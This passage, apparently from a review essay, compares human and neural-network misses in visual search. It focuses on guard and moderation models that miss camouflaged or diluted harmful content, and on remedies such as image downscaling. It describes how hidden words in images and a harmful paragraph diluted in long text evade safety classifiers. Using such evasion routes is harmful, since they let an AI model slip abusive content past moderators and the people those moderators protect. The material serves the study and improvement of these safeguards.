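Dilution can cause misses without any such failure. A harmful paragraph in a Wikipedia article has clear boundaries, and guard models seem to miss it mainly because it is a small share of the text. A high threshold can also cause misses without this failure, as it did when OpenAI's moderation service missed images of self-harm.

### Different misses

The best evidence against the fourth premise comes from cases where machines find what people miss. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues asked people to search for objects, some of which were far too large for their surroundings. People often missed these objects, even when they looked straight at them. Neural networks did not have this problem, but they mistook other things of the wrong size for the target more readily than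 people did. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people's misses are a side effect of a useful strategy of ignoring objects of an impossible size, which saves time and prevents false alarms.

Other comparisons also found differences between people and networks. In *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations*, an object-detection network correctly recognised all five of the images that people found hardest. The network therefore did not share people's failures on those images, but five images chosen because people failed on them are weak evidence about overall ability. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* compared how people and the image network VGG-16 process objects that partly cover one another. People tend to see a partly covered object as complete, which makes it hard to find among complete ones, but VGG-16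 showed no such effect.

Models also differ in how closely their search resembles people's. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* found that networks built to detect every object in a scene searched almost perfectly however many items were present, while a network built to give each image a single label had limits like those of people.

Similar accuracy would not be enough to establish the fourth premise, because two observers can each miss 20% of items without missing the same ones. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* makes the related point that equal performance does not imply similar processing. Researchers therefore compare answers item by item. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) uses a measure called error consistency,

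κ = (A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and E is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same items, and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

This measure needs tests on which both observers sometimes succeed. With people at 82.9% and the best model at 8.4% on words in scenes, E is 0.226. Even if the model succeeded only where people did, A would be 0.255 and κ just 0.04. Benchmarks on which models fail almost every item can therefore show a large difference in ability, but they provide very little evidence about whether models find the same items difficult as people do.

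### Shared and separate remedies

Some remedies for missing hidden words help both people and models. People squint or step back, and some models do better with a smaller picture. Seeing the solution helps people recognise a black-and-white Mooney image, and training on pairs of plain and camouflaged figures helps models. But the benefit for people may be limited to that one picture, while Zhang and colleagues' models improved on new pictures after thousands of examples.

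Instructions work less well on models than on people. Telling people to search helped some of them find Gottschaldt's figures, but models still scored 1% or less when told to attend to the shading.

The remedies for other misses, such as dividing a long text into chunks or training a probe on matched harmless examples, have no close human counterpart. An operator can correct a shifted threshold by choosing a new number, whereas people need practice to move their criterion.

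### Conditions for a fair comparison

Some differences between people and machines may come from the test rather than from their abilities. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does under particular conditions). He recommends giving machines the limits people have, giving people the limits machines have, and adapting the task so it measures the same ability in both.

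The comparisons on hidden words give people an advantage. Participants in İncidelen and colleagues' study could take as long as they liked and view the pictures from any distance, while each model received a single version at a fixed size. When the models were given a smaller version, the difference disappeared, with people reading 98.7% of the shaded texts and the models 94–100%. The models were able to read the shaded letters, but the full-size image prevented them from doing so.

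A larger gap remains on the moderation images. Peng and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 59.0 by giving it the original and a reduced copy together. People scored 98.6, so this closed a little under half of the gap. The rest may be due to the model's ability, or each picture may need a different size.

People and models also had different tasks in CamHarmTI. The 114 people received general guidelines, while the models received detailed rules to judge only literal wording and treat incomplete sentences as neutral. A model that overlooked the hidden word was following its instructions when it passed the post. The reading scores are therefore better evidence of a perceptual gap than the harm verdicts.

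### A source of hypotheses

An analogy can suggest good experiments even if its premises are partly false. Li and colleagues tried smaller pictures because people see hidden words better from a distance, and Zhang and colleagues designed their training around separating figure from ground. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* reports that machines detected objects better when they used people's expectations about scenes. It also suggests that people depend less on one setting because they often see an object move against a still background, which lets them learn the two separately. Training on random backgrounds gives an image network a similar opportunity.

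The analogy can also lead to remedies that fail. In *SemVink*, shrinking a picture helped models find a hidden word, but almost every attempt to imitate squinting at the same picture failed. Peng and colleagues later got good results by filtering out fine detail, so the outcome depends on the method and the model.

In research on rare targets, people become more reluctant to report a target after many pictures without one. A prompted language model might do the same after a long run of harmless posts in one conversation. To test this, researchers could place the same harmful and harmless posts after runs of different lengths and measure d′ and the criterion c separately. If c rose while d′ held steady, the result would match the human one, and resetting the conversation would be an obvious remedy to try. If d′ fell as well, dilution would be a more likely explanation.
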